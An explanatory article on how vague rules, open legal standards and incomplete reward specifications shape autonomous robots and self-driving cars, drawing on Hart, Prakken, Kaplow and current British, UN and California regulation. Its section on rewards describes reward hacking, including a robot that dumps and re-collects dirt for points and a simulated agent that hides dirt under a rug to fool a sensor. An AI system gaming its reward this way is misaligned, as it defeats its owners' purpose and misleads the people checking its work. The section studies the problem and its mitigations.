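# How underspecified rules and norms shape the behaviour of autonomous robots

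## What it means for a robot's rule to be underspecified

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and chooses physical actions without a person directing each one. Examples include driverless cars and the mobile arms that tidy kitchens in research laboratories. People govern these machines with traffic laws, safety standards, spoken instructions and unwritten customs. They made most of these rules for humans to interpret. A driver required to keep a "safe distance", for example, works out the distance herself and keeps a longer one in the rain.

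A rule is underspecified when it does not settle what to do in some situation the robot will meet. If a rule leaves a distance open, for example, something must still set a definite value, because the robot's motors run on numbers. Nearly every rule is underspecified by this definition, so what matters in practice is who or what supplies the missing part, and whether anybody notices. A specification is any statement of what a robot should do, whether a law, a formula, a written instruction, a set of examples or a reward (a score that training tries to increase). A norm is a shared expectation about behaviour, written or unwritten.

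### Five kinds of gap

In a hypothetical example, the owner of a household robot, an arm on a wheeled base, tells it, "Clear the table before the guests arrive." The table holds dirty plates, a half-eaten apple, a full glass of wine, some loose papers and a child's unfinished jigsaw.

The word "clear" is vague because it has no sharp boundary. A bare tabletop is clear and one with a heap of plates is not, but the word doesn't specify whether three crumbs and a vase are acceptable. Looking more closely at the crumbs wouldn't settle the question, since somebody has to decide where to draw the line. Food raises the same difficulty, because no definition specifies how many bites turn an apple into rubbish. The table-cleaning test in *Action Contextualization* (2024), a study of robot planning with language models, included one whole apple and one half-eaten one, with a trash can beside the table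 for leftovers.

An instruction is ambiguous when it has more than one distinct meaning, and a single further fact can settle which is intended. "Clear the table" may mean taking away the dishes after a meal or removing everything on it, and the house may have two tables. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) opens with a similar case, in which a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there are several bowls on the counter. The wrong bowl could damage the oven or start a fire.

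Now suppose that at half past six the guests telephone to cancel. Neither the owner's words nor her intentions when she spoke covered that case. This is silence, the case nobody foresaw. Asking what she meant does not help, so one can only ask what she would want now. Legal theorists call a related problem open texture, meaning that the use of a general word is settled in ordinary cases but not in unforeseen ones.

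The jigsaw is different because the words plainly cover it, as it is on the table, but the owner would say at once that she did not mean to include it. She left the exception unstated because no human helper would have needed it. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) gives several such limits: a robot should not put a soft toy on a hot stove or give peanuts to a person with a nut allergy, and it should keep a wine glass upright when moving it. The paper describes these limits as hard to list exhaustively.

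Adding a broader exception to a rule often replaces one gap with another, because the robot still has to recognise when the exception applies. Prakken's 2016 workshop paper, *On how AI & law can help autonomous systems obey the law*, illustrates this with an old American inheritance case. A grandson had killed his grandfather and then claimed his share of the estate. The statute entitled him to it, but the court refused. A programmer could add the clause "unless the heir would profit from his own wrongdoing", but the software would still need some way to recognise that inheriting from a man one has killed counts as profiting from wrongdoing. Similarly, a robot clearing a dinner table under the rule "leave anything that somebody still needs" would need some way to recognise what somebody still needs.

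Finally, two rules can conflict even when each is clear. The owner has a standing order that the robot make no noise while the baby sleeps. Plates clatter unless the robot moves them slowly, and if it moves them slowly enough not to wake the baby, it won't finish before the guests arrive.

Asimov's short story *Runaround* (1942) is built on a conflict between two rules. Its robots follow three laws. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm; it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law; and it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the first two. On Mercury, an engineer sends a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool. He gives the order casually, which weakens the effect of the Second Law, and the manufacturer has strengthened the Third Law in Speedy because it is an expensive model. Gas near the pool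 corrodes iron, so the danger grows as Speedy approaches. At a certain distance the two laws balance exactly, and Speedy circles the pool there. When the engineers add more of the gas, Speedy backs off for a while and then returns to circling. One of them has to walk out into lethal sunlight so that the First Law outweighs the other two.

The laws as written settle the case. Obedience ranks above self-preservation, so Speedy should have fetched the selenium. Speedy stalled because the builders turned the ranking into adjustable strengths, which varied with the tone of an order and the price of the machine. Real navigation software that adds up attractions and repulsions can stall in much the same way where they cancel.

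### From the instruction to the movement

Robot software identifies objects and their positions from camera images (perception), estimates what will happen next (prediction), picks the next step (planning) and turns that step into motor commands (movement). Some robots have a separate program for each job, while in others a learned model does several. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) describes a table-clearing robot with two layers. The upper layer is a model that takes in camera images and the user's request and produces a short command such as "grasp the cup". It produces a new command every second, or immediately if the user speaks. The lower layer is a vision-language-action model, which turns that command and camera images into robot movements.

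A programmer can settle part of the vagueness of "clear" in the invented instruction when writing the software for perception, one of the four jobs. For example, the software might give each plate a dirtiness score between 0 and 1, and the programmer might decide that anything above 0.3 counts as dirty. That number is a threshold, the point at which a program starts to treat a vague condition as met. The owner will never see the line of code that sets it.

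The robot has to predict a deadline and whether anyone will come back for the wine. A programmer might set the deadline by choosing a margin, say ten minutes before the time in the calendar. Whether anyone will come back for the wine is harder to reduce to a number, so a developer is more likely to rely on a learned preference, a tendency that the software acquires from recorded examples or people's corrections.

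Much of what an instruction leaves out is filled in during planning. The robot of Shi and colleagues had to treat reusable plastic cups as dishes and paper cups as trash, though "clean up only the trash" does not specify this. By default it put away every item, and its training recordings showed full table cleanings. A version without the upper layer often went back to clearing everything when the user had asked for only the yellowish things. *GR-3 Technical Report* (2025) similarly describes training recordings of the whole job labelled only "clean up the dining table", so what counts as a clean table depends heavily on what the recorded people did.

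A general language model can interpret an underspecified rule. *Growing from Exploration* (2024) includes the log of a system whose user asked it to put rubbish in the bin and useful objects on the shelf. The table held a basket, a remote control, a water bottle, a box and a sheet of white paper, and the model's written reasoning was that papers could usually be considered rubbish. That is a reasonable guess in general, but a particular sheet of paper might be a tax return. Developers can narrow the model's interpretations by giving it a robot constitution, a list of behavioural rules in ordinary language.

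Even "pick up the glass" doesn't specify speed, grip or tilt. A champagne glass has to stay level when it is full but not when it is empty. An engineer may set limits on speed, grip and tilt in the controller, or the robot may copy whatever the human demonstrators happened to do.

A developer can also have the robot ask a person to fill the gap while it is working. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, a language model proposes several next steps, each with a confidence score. The developer chooses a tolerated error rate ε, and a statistical method called conformal prediction uses earlier cases with known right answers to set a cut-off for the scores. The options above the cut-off include the right one with probability at least 1 − ε. If one option remains, the robot acts, and if several remain, it asks. This works well for the bowls example. But ε is itself a threshold the developer sets for how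 sure the robot must be, and the guarantee holds only while new situations resemble the earlier ones, which they do not when no rule covers the situation.

*Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) notes that a question people find hard to answer may bring a wrong or uncertain answer, and so lead to more questions. Its system therefore weighs how well a question separates the candidate objects against how easily a person can answer it, and keeps asking until one object is left. The robot must first recognise that the instruction is ambiguous, and *CLUE* (2026) still describes detecting ambiguity in a particular scene as an open question.

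*Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, defines the term as the stable, stopped state to which a driver or an automated system brings a road vehicle when a trip cannot continue, to reduce the risk of a crash or other loss. BSI (2023) defines remote assistance as information or advice that a distant person gives to an automated vehicle, its occupants or other road users when some event calls for it, without driving the vehicle. Philip Koopman, a specialist in vehicle safety, told AutoVision News, in *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, that frequent calls for assistance are not a safety problem. He worries instead about the vehicle that should have called and "is driving confused without realizing it".

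A bad outcome can have causes other than a gap in the rule. Suppose the wine glass ends up broken. If the camera software never detected the glass, perception failed. If the gripper slipped, the engineering failed. If the owner had said "leave the glasses" and the robot took one anyway, it disobeyed a clear rule. The fault lies in what the instruction left open only if the robot cleared the full glass because "clear the table" seemed to include it. A rough test is whether a competent person, with the same words and the same view of the room, would also have had to guess, though real cases often have more than one cause.

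### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

People who call robots unpredictable may have any of three complaints in mind, and the remedies differ.

Different developers can build different behaviour from the same underspecified rule. Told to clear the table, one company's robot removes the dishes and another's removes everything. Each may behave consistently, but a person who knows only the instruction cannot tell which behaviour she will get. The term *minimal risk condition* leaves similar room for variation on the road. In the examples from Connected Automated Driving's entry on the term, a car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might pull on to the hard shoulder and stop gently, while a slow town shuttle with a damaged forward sensor might halt on the spot. Both satisfy the definition, and a commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) called the term ambiguous.

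Experiments that swap one model for another give less clear evidence of this. When Shi and colleagues kept the arm software but replaced their upper model with OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o, the robot behaved quite differently, and their own model scored over 40% higher on average at choosing commands that matched the user's request. But many of GPT-4o's commands were mistakes. It sometimes labelled every object "plate" or "spoon", which is a failure to identify objects rather than a different interpretation of "clean up". A tighter rule would narrow the difference between two defensible interpretations, but it would not help a model identify objects.

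The second complaint is that one robot behaves differently in situations that look alike. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) tested π0.5, a vision-language-action model, on simulated kitchen tasks, with 50 arrangements of the scene for each phrase. The model succeeded every time with "switch on the stove" and "fire up the stove", but only 6% of the time with "turn on the stove" and 2% with "switch on the hot plate", which arguably means something slightly different. Anyone would take the three stove phrases as the same instruction, so the rule has no gap and rewording it is the wrong fix, even if a particular wording happens to help.

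Watts and Cui searched for extreme pairs of phrases, which makes the typical effect look larger than it is. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026) found that rewording an object's name changed π0.5's success rate by no more than 5 percentage points, averaged over 13 tasks. For SmolVLA, another model, a reworded name together with a heavier object cut success from 71% to 12%, and the rewording accounted for most of the fall. Seemingly in contrast, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *LIBERO-Plus* that the models they tested tended not to respond to the words at all, while modest changes, such as to the camera position or the robot's starting pose, cut success from 95% to below 30%. Watts and Cui suggest that these results are compatible because a model responds to language only where its training taught it to. Of the pairs of phrases they compared, 44% showed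 a large difference on tasks from the model's final round of training, compared with 5% on other tasks, which is about what chance would produce. All of these results come from simulation.

The third complaint is about behaviour that is entirely consistent but still surprises the people nearby. Prakken recounts how Californian police stopped a self-driving Google car for driving too slowly. Google had capped its cars at 25 mph in 35 mph zones for safety, and this one was doing 24 with a long queue behind it. Anyone who knew about the cap could have predicted the car's speed, but that didn't help the drivers in the queue. The traffic rule forbids driving so slowly as to block "the normal and reasonable movement of traffic" unless safety requires it, and human drivers judge that by experience. Prakken concludes that legal rules should guide such machines without wholly governing them, because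 custom and common sense sometimes override the letter of the law. He gives the example of a queue of cars all moving a few miles an hour over the limit, where a robot car that kept pace would be speeding but would surprise nobody on the road.

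## Why rules are left open, and what theory predicts when a machine applies them

Legislators rarely write rules that spell out what to do in every situation, and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that they would fail if they tried. California's rule against driving too slowly, for example, does not list a minimum speed for every road, hour and kind of weather.

### Open texture

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart discusses a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers cars and buses. Bicycles, roller skates and aeroplanes share some features with cars but lack others, so the word "vehicle" leaves it unclear whether they count. Hart calls this feature of general words open texture. Whoever applies the rule must choose, by asking whether the new case is similar enough to the plain ones in the respects that matter. Guidelines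 on interpretation reduce the uncertainty but cannot remove it, because they too consist of general words.

Hart traces the problem to two human limits. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of circumstances, so their aims are partly unformed. When they banned cars from the park, they decided that quiet there matters more than motorists' convenience, but not whether it matters more than a child's pleasure in an electric toy car. Somebody has to decide that for the first time when a toy car turns up. Better language software may help a robot work out what the lawmakers meant, but that won't settle questions they never decided.

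Lon Fuller, replying to Hart in 1958, concluded that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without knowing its purpose. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) retells his counterexample, in which patriots want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, yet Fuller doubted that the ban on vehicles covered it. Hart believed that plain cases needed no inquiry into purpose, and that sceptics about legal rules had generalised from the difficult cases that reach appeal courts.

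For a robot guarding the park gate, Hart's and Fuller's views predict different failures. If Hart is right, software that recognises vehicles reliably will apply the rule correctly almost every time and need help only with borderline cases such as roller skates. If Fuller is right, the robot can identify the truck correctly and still misapply the rule, with nothing in its data to mark the case as hard. Both may be partly right. Prakken expects most situations that a robot meets to be legally mundane, which supports Hart on how often trouble arises, but the robot could still fail to notice that it needs help with a case like the truck.

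Training a robot on examples instead of verbal instructions also leaves open which details matter. In Hart's example, one father tells his son that every man and boy must take off his hat in church, while another takes off his own hat and tells his son to watch. The second boy has to work out whether it matters which hand his father used, how fast he moved and whether he put the hat under the seat. He manages because he knows roughly what adults care about. A robot trained on recordings of people clearing tables has the same problem and less of that knowledge.

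### When to pay for a rule's content

Lawmakers can choose how much to leave open. They can write a bright-line rule, such as a speed limit of 50 km/h, whose content is fixed in advance, or an open standard, such as "drive with reasonable care", whose content is settled case by case. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), an economic analysis of law, treats this as a choice about when to work out what the law requires. With a speed limit, the legislature does most of the work of deciding how fast is safe on a given street once, before anyone drives there. With a standard, each driver has to judge what is safe when deciding how to act, and a court has to judge it again when assessing what the driver did.

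Suppose working out a good rule costs R, and applying a standard costs s more per decision than looking up a rule. Over n decisions, the rule is cheaper when R < n × s. A speed limit on a busy street easily meets this condition, but a detailed code for meeting escaped cattle on a motorway probably doesn't. Kaplow separates the choice between rules and standards from the question of how complicated a law is. A fifty-page table of speeds is still a bright-line rule, because its content is set before anyone acts.

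Conventional software, in which a programmer writes out every condition, cannot leave part of a rule to be decided when the rule is applied. If the law requires a car to keep a safe distance, for example, the program brakes when the measured gap is smaller than a required gap, which a developer must define before the car moves. The required gap may be a constant, or a formula that gives a larger gap at higher speeds and in rain. Either way, the developer has privately turned the legislature's open standard into a bright-line rule that the car follows.

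Such a rule lacks some of the advantages of an ordinary speed limit. Other road users cannot look it up. A court need not accept it, and may find after a crash that the gap was too short even though the car kept to it exactly. Every car with the same software also follows the same rule, whereas human drivers make different guesses and adjust after a scare. Google's 25 mph cap was a rule of this kind. Developers have to write many such rules because statutes and treaties contain many open standards. Even a numerical limit leaves them with choices to make, as an experiment with automated speeding tickets found.

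The derivation assumes conventional software. A robot that uses a general language model can interpret a rule while it works. In *Growing from Exploration*, for example, the model judged a sheet of white paper to be rubbish without comparing it with any threshold. The prediction does not literally hold for systems like this, because nobody wrote a bright line.

The developer still chooses the model, its training and any robot constitution beforehand, and people outside the company learn how the model interprets the rule only when the robot acts. An engineer who finds a robot washing clean plates can raise the dirtiness threshold from 0.3 to 0.4, but when a model decides at run time what to do with a sheet of paper, there is no such number to change. As Hart pointed out, an official who decides whether the park rule covers a toy car also makes the rule more definite for the next case. A model's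 decision about one sheet of paper does not settle what happens to the next unless somebody records it and feeds it back.

Some designs mix the two methods. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, the developer sets a fixed threshold for how sure the robot must be before it acts without asking, but leaves a language model to interpret the instruction.

### Dutch traffic law as a test case

Traffic law ought to be an easy case for a machine. In *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*, Prakken points out that it applies to a fairly closed and predictable world, consists mostly of concrete instructions and hardly ever depends on what a driver was thinking. He examines what the Dutch rules would require of a fully autonomous car by analysing legal texts, not by testing vehicles. His remarks about what cars can recognise are the part most likely to be outdated, because they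 come from around the time of his short conference version, *On Making Autonomous Vehicles Respect Traffic Law* (2017).

Exceptions and conflicts between rules are fairly manageable. Dutch drivers must keep right, except in a motorway traffic jam, and a police officer's directions override both provisions. A program can store the provisions with an order of priority, or convert them automatically into rules with the exceptions spelled out. The regulations supply most of the ranking. For instance, signs prevail over general rules, and the lower of two conflicting speed limits applies. Prakken considers the logic of handling exceptions and conflicts essentially solved, and other researchers have rewritten traffic rules as formulas. But the text does not resolve some conflicts. Drivers who are reversing, turning or changing lanes must give way to all other traffic, which can conflict with the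 ordinary rules on priority. The Dutch Supreme Court had to decide in 2002 that the rule for these manoeuvres takes precedence.

Vague terms are harder. Drivers must keep right "as much as possible", which Prakken takes to mean as far right as is reasonable in the traffic, rather than as far as is physically possible. They may use the hard shoulder only in an emergency, and must stop at a yellow light unless they are too close to stop reasonably. The broadest provision is Article 5 of the Road Traffic Act, which forbids behaviour that endangers or impedes traffic, or may do so. It applies to dangerous conduct that no specific rule covers. It also makes an exception to any specific rule when following it would cause danger or obstruction, so a programmer can never list all the exceptions.

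Other provisions are clear to people but require common sense or good perception from a car. Road users must not cut across a motorised funeral procession, so the car has to recognise one. Prakken cites a 2014 magazine report that Google's car detected pedestrians as column-shaped blurs of pixels, and so could not have spotted a police officer waving at traffic to stop. That would be a failure of perception, since the duty to obey the officer is clear.

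Liability law requires something closer to local knowledge. The owner of a car that hits a cyclist or pedestrian must pay unless the accident was due to force majeure (roughly, something beyond the driver's control), and Dutch courts seldom accept that it was. They expect drivers to anticipate other people's mistakes. One court remarked that it is not unusual for cyclists in a city like Amsterdam to ride in the dark without lights. Local drivers know this, but the traffic regulations do not mention it.

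Prakken assesses three ways to design a car that obeys such a body of law. In one, regimentation, engineers build the car so that it cannot behave unlawfully, and verify this before release. This works only as far as they can foresee what the car will meet, and they cannot foresee enough on an open road. He also cites a warning from Leenes and Lucivero that the scenarios companies use for testing may rest on an incomplete picture of the law, which is difficult to check because nobody has written it out.

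A car could instead reason about the law as it drives, using a stored version of the rules. Logic can handle exceptions that somebody has entered, but it cannot recognise when a new one is needed or determine what counts as danger. Human lawyers turn to past cases for these questions. Prakken doubts that a car could do the same, because the relevant Dutch decisions are too few and too inconsistent to yield driving instructions. Many existing programs for arguing from precedent were also designed to help one side in a dispute, which is a different task from choosing a lane.

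The remaining approach is to train the car in a wide range of situations so that it acquires lawful habits without explicit legal reasoning. Engineers can check its behaviour only by testing, which cannot guarantee that it will obey the law. Prakken thinks training may be realistic for modest systems, but that for advanced robots in daily life it might require solving the whole problem of giving machines common sense. Language models have weakened his objection to run-time reasoning, since they can at least propose an exception that nobody programmed in. But they are also trained systems, so his point about the missing guarantee applies equally to them.

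Prakken ends by favouring agreed standards for driving behaviour, drawn up by government, industry and possibly insurers. These standards would only need to set out a policy that complies with a vague term, without capturing its full legal meaning, so a car could stay well within what is clearly allowed. But some provisions can be broken by too much caution as well as too little. Article 5 forbids obstruction as well as danger, and Prakken concludes that the slow Google car would have broken it.

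### Rewards as incomplete contracts

A developer who trains a robot by reward writes the specification as a formula, which can have gaps even though it may contain no vague words. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare a reward to a contract between an employer and a worker. In economic theory, a complete contract would specify what the worker receives for every action in every possible state of the world. Real contracts leave out much of this. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

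People leave contracts incomplete for reasons that mostly apply to rewards too. Neither contracting parties nor reward designers can think of everything, and writing extra clauses or coding extra conditions takes effort. Courts cannot verify some facts, and engineers do not know how to make a machine learn some of the things they want from it. Sometimes the parties deliberately leave a term for later, when they will know more, just as a designer may plan to revise the reward after a trial. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that badly specified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

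Suppose a developer gives a cleaning robot one point for each unit of dirt it collects, and the room holds 10 units. A robot that cleans the room once and stops earns 10 points. A robot that repeatedly tips the dirt out and collects it again, taking five minutes per round, completes 12 rounds in an hour and earns 120 points. If the robot finds the second behaviour during training, the points will favour it. The formula is precise, but it omits a condition the owner would have thought too obvious to state, that the dirt should stay collected.

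Once the developer notices the trick, they can easily fix it by subtracting one point for each unit released. Each round of dumping and recollecting is then worth −10 + 10 = 0, so the total stays at 10. But the new formula still rewards the robot for collecting soil that it spilled by knocking over a plant pot. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) raises the same concern about robots that create work for themselves. It also notes a different flaw in rewarding a robot for seeing no mess, which is that the robot could earn the reward by blocking its own view.

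*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives an exact condition for when a simplified reward, or proxy, allows this. In its example, a robot can clean any set of rooms in a house. The proxy is hackable exactly when the true reward is strictly higher for one set of rooms and the proxy is strictly higher for another. Suppose cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is truly worth 1, 1.5 and 3. Cleaning only the kitchen is then worth more than cleaning the other two rooms (3 against 2.5), but a proxy of one point per room gives it a lower score (1 against 2). The dirt example has the same structure, since the owner prefers a single cleaning but twelve rounds of dumping earn more points.

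Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained a simulated agent in a room with a related loophole. The room was a grid of 25 squares, four of them dirty and one holding a bin. The agent could carry dirt to the bin or lay a rug over it, and it earned points for squares that did not look dirty to a sensor. The trained agent covered two patches of dirt and took none to the bin, yet scored 23 out of a possible 24 points. Osei then trained a second agent with a penalty for covering dirt and for finishing with dirt still in hand. This agent covered nothing and took two of the four patches to the bin.

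The penalty may not explain all of the difference between the agents, because the second agent also trained for longer and learned partly from demonstrations of honest cleaning. Both agents worked in a single layout. The first agent's figures are also slightly inconsistent, since the number of clean-looking squares rose by three, from 20 to 23, but Osei lists only two changed squares.

Osei also proves that in this grid the sensor's gain always equals the dirt delivered plus the number of penalised events. The proof works because dirt can leave the sensor's view in only three ways: the agent covers it, delivers it or is still carrying it at the end. Osei built the grid, so could list them all. Hart wrote that lawmakers could provide for every possibility in advance if the world had a finite number of features and they knew every combination. That condition holds in a small simulation but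 not in a real kitchen.

Economists also suggest weaker incentives for work that is only partly measurable. Teachers paid by their pupils' test scores may teach to the test and neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can produce better teaching. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to self-driving cars. A developer can easily reward a car for arriving quickly but not for accommodating other drivers, so it may be wise to keep the reward for speed weak. Halving the cleaning robot's points would not help, because it has no other reward to weigh them against.

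### Whether precision helps

Hart objects to closing gaps with more precise rules because a lawmaker who fixes the meaning of a word in advance gains predictability but decides future cases without knowing what they will contain, and some of those decisions will defeat the rule's purpose. Stopping, looking and listening before a crossing is a sensible precaution that has almost no downside, unless the car is taking a man who is bleeding to death to hospital. A standard of due care lets the driver, and later a court, take the dying man into account. On this argument, a developer who turns "reasonable" into a number removes flexibility that the legislature left in on purpose.

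Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a vague rule works only if somebody completes it. They imagine a worker whose contract pays her for each box she carries across a room. The contract does not mention vases, but when one appears in her path she walks around it, because she might otherwise have to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed. Courts and custom have added an implied term to her contract. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore the vase, because it has no access to the institutions that fill the gaps in her contract.

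This shows that vagueness alone does not help a robot, but leaves open whether precision would. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think it is impossible to write all of a community's norms into a machine. An instruction to disturb the surroundings as little as possible protects the vase, but it is wrong if the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need. It may be right again if those patients consider the vase sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield would rather build machines that can work out what the local norms require, as the worker does. They proposed this in 2018 as a research programme, without a working system. Today's language models may supply many of the implied terms, but how reliably they do so has to be tested.

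A court cannot shame a robot, but it can still influence the robot's behaviour by making its owner or manufacturer pay damages. Prakken treats Dutch liability rules as guidance on how to drive because a rational driver wants to avoid paying damages. A human driver can also learn immediately from an angry horn, whereas a robot usually changes its behaviour only after an engineer hears about the incident, understands it and changes the software.

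People near the robot could shorten that delay. *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (2024) proposes that a person report how much of a task the robot has completed. A cleaning robot that kept dumping its dirt would collect points without making progress, and the person's reports would reveal the mismatch. In the study, progress reports had an average correlation of 0.83 with a reward function learned from demonstrations, compared with 0.19 for simple numerical ratings. This suggests that the reports carry useful information, but it does not measure how well they expose a robot that is exploiting its reward.

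Hart thought fixed rules work well where one feature of a situation nearly always outweighs the others, as with killing, or where people mainly need to agree on something, as with which side of the road to drive on. The first case probably includes a limit on how hard a household robot may press against a person. Rubbish is harder to define in a fixed rule, because whether a piece of paper counts depends so much on whose it is and what is written on it. For some matters in between, Hart described legislatures that set a broad requirement, such as a "safe system" of work, and leave a specialist body to fix the details for each industry after an inquiry. Prakken's agreed driving standards would work in a similar way. If the body setting them published its numbers, other road users could read them and object, which they cannot do with a threshold in a company's private code.

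## Laws and treaties that set robots an open standard

Prakken hoped that government and industry would agree on standards to fill in the vague parts of traffic law. Legislators who write laws for robots have also mostly chosen open standards, leaving the details to a regulator, a manufacturer, a standards body or, after something has gone wrong, a court.

The wording of a law shows which phrase is left open and who may decide its meaning, but it can't be used to predict how a robot will behave. In San Bruno, California, for example, police officers watched a driverless Waymo taxi make an illegal U-turn, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026).

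### Britain's careful and competent driver

Under section 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels "safely" if it does so "to an acceptably safe standard", and "legally" if it has "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". The second definition allows for some infractions but sets no maximum rate. The Secretary of State for Transport decides what is acceptable, with the help of a statement of safety principles. Section 2 of the Act requires the minister to aim for safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers".

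The Department for Transport (2026) published a draft of the statement in *Automated vehicles* in June. The draft sets the standard at "equivalent to" and lists ten principles, such as obeying traffic law, behaving predictably and adapting to the weather. Under one principle, a vehicle that meets a hazard should take "safe, timely and contextually appropriate action". This explains one open phrase with another, as Hart said guidelines on interpretation must.

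The department had already asked the public and the industry what careful and competent driving is, but no clear definition emerged. Most people listed behaviours, such as anticipating hazards and avoiding harsh braking. Participants in six workshops often found the phrase somewhat ambiguous, and one suggested using the advanced driving exam as a benchmark. Two public authorities have made the phrase more definite. Britain's driving-test agency has adapted the framework its examiners use to assess drivers. The Dutch vehicle authority, which is working on automated lane-keeping, takes the phrase to mean a driver good enough to enter examiner training. The Dutch benchmark is probably stricter, since many people who pass a driving test would not qualify to train as examiners.

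Suppose two self-driving cars go down a residential street with vans parked on both sides. One slows to 15 mph at every gap from which a child might step out. The other keeps to 25 mph, moves towards the middle of the road where there is room, and relies on braking sooner than a person could. Both developers can say that a careful and competent driver would approve, the first because its car anticipates hazards and the second because its car reacts quickly and makes smooth progress.

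Some respondents wanted a number instead, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The department decided against one, mainly because small trials would not produce enough data. A rough calculation supports this. Great Britain has about five road deaths per billion vehicle miles. If a fleet drives n miles without a death, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/n deaths per mile. That bound matches the national rate when n is 600 million. A hundred cars that each covered 50,000 miles a year would take 120 years to drive that far.

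Injuries are more common than deaths, so evidence about them accumulates faster. The department cites research by Waymo that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles in the United States. But it warns that one operator's results may not apply to others or to British roads. It also notes that safety varies between types of road, that some police forces' collision records are unreliable, and that a car's safety could be checked against a collision target only after the minister had authorised the car.

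The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. The law firm CMS's briefing, *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for the full regime, including authorisation, so developers are unlikely to face the test before then.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

A new UN regulation uses almost the same phrase. The Department for Transport quotes it as requiring, as a general concept, that an automated driving system's level of safety be "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". The UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved the text in June 2026. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected it to enter into force in about a month. But in a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries party to the underlying treaty six months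 to object. The regulation was not yet in force in December 2026, and will take effect when the six months end, in late January 2027, unless more than a fifth of those countries object.

The manufacturer first decides what the phrase means in practice, and a national approval authority then judges the result. Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of cars in use and its safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough). His explanation appears in a session report in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs.

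Draft guidance would have each manufacturer explain how it applies the idea of a competent and careful driver, taking account of national differences. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the manufacturer may compare its car with a reference driver, assess a set of behaviours, or do both. The guidance does not treat any of these options as better than the others.

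The choice of method can change how a car drives. Suppose one company models a human who takes 0.75 seconds to react, and requires its car to avoid every crash that this human would avoid. If the car reacts in 0.2 seconds, it starts braking 0.55 seconds sooner than the human would. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a car travels 16.5 metres in that time, so the company could let its car follow 16.5 metres closer than the human and still avoid the same crashes, provided both brake equally hard. Another company decides that a careful driver leaves a two-second gap, which is 60 metres at the same speed. If the modelled human also leaves 60 metres, the first company's car can follow at 43.5 metres. The driver in front might well consider that less careful, though the crash risk is no higher on the first company's assumptions.

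The forum may not adopt the guidance until March 2027, according to the timetable in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The regulation could therefore take effect about two months before the official explanation of its central phrase is adopted.

### How California cites a car with no driver

Until July 2026, a California police officer who saw a driverless car commit a moving violation had nobody to cite. Jonathan Groveman of the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) told the Los Angeles Times that a citation had to go to a licensed person and counted against that person's licence. The traffic rules applied to the car, so the gap was in the procedure for enforcing them. Driverless cars could still get parking tickets, and driverless taxis received 589 in San Francisco in 2024, according to a Washington Post count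 repeated in SAN's *No driver, no ticket*.

Since 1 July 2026, an officer who sees an alleged violation has been able to issue the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The officer may tell the car's remote operator that the notice is coming, according to California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). The DMV then reviews the incident and investigates if necessary. Groveman chose the manufacturer because it is the one able to correct the car's behaviour. A company that does not comply could lose its operating permit, SAN reports.

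The notice identifies who is responsible for a violation, but it doesn't always settle what counts as one. California's basic speed law forbids driving faster than is "reasonable or prudent" for the weather, visibility and traffic. In fog, one driverless car might slow to 35 mph so that it can stop within the distance its cameras cover. Another might continue at 55 because its radar detects vehicles much further ahead. An officer might issue a notice to the second car because a person driving at 55 in that fog would plainly be reckless. Its manufacturer could reply that "visibility" should mean what the car can detect. The officer and then the DMV would have to decide whether the word, written with human drivers in mind, includes what a radar detects.

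California also has some fixed limits. Companies must respond to emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, according to CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*. Before applying to deploy a light vehicle commercially, a manufacturer must prepare a safety case and complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The mileage is easy to check, but it is far too small to measure the risk of a fatal crash.

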